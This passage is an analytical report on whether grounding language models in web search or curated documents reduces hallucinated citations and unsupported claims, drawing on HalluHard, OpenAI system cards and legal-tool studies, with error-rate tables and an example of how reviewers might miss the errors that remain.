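In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and sorted the errors by type. They prepared 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Software fetched the sources, and a judge model checked whether each reference was real and correct and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as hallucinated.

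In one case, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Checking that the paper exists would not have exposed the error.

The table gives results for two models on questions about research papers. The second column is the total minus the bad references. The last column applies the invented catch rates of 95% for bad references and 40% for unsupported claims.

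| Per 100 claims | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | Total | Undetected at the invented rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 | 13.9 |

Search reduced the total number of errors for both models. Unsupported claims with a good reference rose from 63% to 88% of GPT-5.2's errors and from 54% to 76% of Claude's, but the number of such claims hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and halved for Claude.

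Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from better references, which a reviewer with a lookup tool could have checked. Search still helped, because it left the reviewer with more usable claims. If the reviewer discarded every claim with a bad reference, about 72 of every 100 claims written without search would remain, and 66% of those would be unsupported. With search, about 94 would remain, and 49% of those would be unsupported.

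Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the persistent errors. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often cited papers whose details they could not check. Claude also cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. A curated collection already converted to text would remove the first problem, so these models might make fewer errors there than on the open web.

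The benefit was less consistent in other subjects. On medical guidelines, search reduced the share of claims that were hallucinated from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude. On legal questions, most of which came from the set that Magesh and colleagues used, Claude's rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's went from 33.5% to 35.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In programming, where each response was scored as a whole, search halved GPT-5.2's rate but raised Claude's from 25.7% to 29.0%.

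These figures have limits. The judge agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about support, but that check covered only ten responses about research papers. The researchers sampled at most five claims from each response, so they did not count the errors in whole answers, and no one reviewed the answers as a user would.

*GhostCite* (2026) found that online search had no consistent effect on how often models gave invalid citations. The rates varied much more between models, from 14% to 95% across 13 models. In *HalluHard*, by contrast, bad references fell sharply with search, and GPT-4 almost stopped inventing links when it searched the web for medical answers. The findings may conflict because products differ in how they search and turn results into citations, and a model that can search may still write a reference from memory.

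Grounding a model in curated documents does not always reduce its total errors. The large medical collection that Kim and colleagues searched did not make GPT-4o more accurate, although guidelines matched to the questions did improve its accuracy in the neurology test.

### Are the remaining errors easier or harder to catch?

Grounding probably removes many errors and makes the rest easier to check. An answer from memory may give a reviewer nothing to compare it with, but if an answer misreads an opinion and links to it, anyone who reads the opinion can find the mistake. Clio, which now sells Vincent AI, argues in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that lawyers can often review a linked authority in seconds per claim. That is enough time to open a case, but seldom enough to understand its holding. Still, reviewers have more time to read real sources if they don't have to find and replace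 30 invented ones.

Reviewers also miss more fabrications than the 95% catch rate in the invented example implies. Most hallucinated references in the biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed remained in the published papers. People who check less carefully for fabrications gain more from a grounded tool, because it seldom produces them. If reviewers caught only 15% of fabrications and 40% of source errors, grounding would cut undetected errors in the example from 33.3 to 10.45 per 100 answers.

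The opposing view is that the errors left after grounding look already verified. Clio itself concedes that the main risk shifts from invented authorities to real ones that the tool mischaracterizes or misapplies. A reversed holding may also get less scrutiny when there are fewer invented cases to arouse suspicion.

The invented example shows how a reviewer could become overconfident for sensible reasons. If the reviewer catches 40% of source errors, they find about 34 errors per 100 answers without documents and about seven with them. The tool then seems almost five times more reliable to the reviewer, who might well start checking less, although as many errors get through as before.

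Cheap lookup software strengthens this view, because a firm could remove most fabrications without grounding by using an automated checker like the one Liu and colleagues tested. Grounding would then help mainly if it also reduced misreadings and wrong citations, as it did for Claude on research questions but not for GPT-5.2.

*HalluHard* is evidence against the idea that grounding replaces fabrications with a larger number of source errors, at least on research questions. On those questions, undetected errors would rise with search only if reviewers checked less well. For GPT-5.2, they would rise if the catch rate for unsupported claims fell from 40% to 36%. For Claude, even if reviewers stopped reading the sources altogether, there would be 23.0 undetected errors per 100 claims with search, compared with 29.2 without it.

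It is still largely unknown whether checking gets worse. The experiment by Ding and colleagues measured trust in cited answers, not missed errors. The law students with Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as those without AI, which is weak evidence against a large increase in missed errors. The evidence is weak partly because the graders may also have missed misreadings that looked verified to the students.

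### How much is due to better models?

Someone who compares a 2026 legal tool with a 2023 chatbot may credit the documents with improvements that came from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a better comparison because it covers an older and a newer model, each with and without web browsing. The models wrote biographies of notable people or gave detailed answers about specific objects and broad concepts. The older model, o3, then listed the factual claims in each response and checked them on the web.

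The table combines the error rates that OpenAI reported without browsing with those it reported with browsing.

| Claims with errors | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | GPT-5-thinking, no browsing | GPT-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Average | 12.7% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 0.8% |

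On average, browsing cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.5 for both o3 and GPT-5-thinking, while switching from o3 to GPT-5-thinking cut it by a factor of about six. GPT-5-thinking made fewer errors without web access than o3 did with it. If o3's grading was biased towards its own answers, the real gap between the models was even larger.

The newer model also made fewer major errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. With browsing available to both models, OpenAI found at least one major error in 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's. Grounding alone cannot explain that drop, since both models could search. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to browse more effectively, so part of the drop may come from better use of documents.

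The jump from o3 to GPT-5 was unusually large. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was smaller, and *HalluHard* shows that search reduced errors more than this upgrade did in every subject except law. Both models in the table used their reasoning mode.

| Change in hallucination rate, in percentage points | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, no search | −13.4 | −12.0 | −9.8 | −9.0 | −11.0 |
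| Adding web search to GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | −22.7 | −25.2 | −16.4 | −15.6 |

Press accounts of OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying a Mashable report, gives average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, about a third lower. Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* reports that web access cut the newer model's rate by nearly half, to 5.8%.

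A model can also make very few factual errors and still cite its sources badly. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that with browsing, less than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions. In Fan and colleagues' *HalluHard*, 35.6% of the same model's legal claims failed with search. Both results can be right, because OpenAI looked for false statements in ordinary conversations, whereas *HalluHard* used hard questions and checked whether the cited source supported each claim. Only the *HalluHard* figure shows how often a lawyer relying on the citations would find that they don't support the claims.

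More recent system cards do not always help separate the causes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, but it does not give separate factuality results for answers with and without search.

Better models still need documents for work that depends on exact sources. A researcher quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* said that GPT-5, without internet access, got half as many citations wrong as GPT-4o, but still got 39% wrong. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, search tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on legal research questions about fivefold. Documents should help even more with questions about a company's private files, which models have not learned in training.
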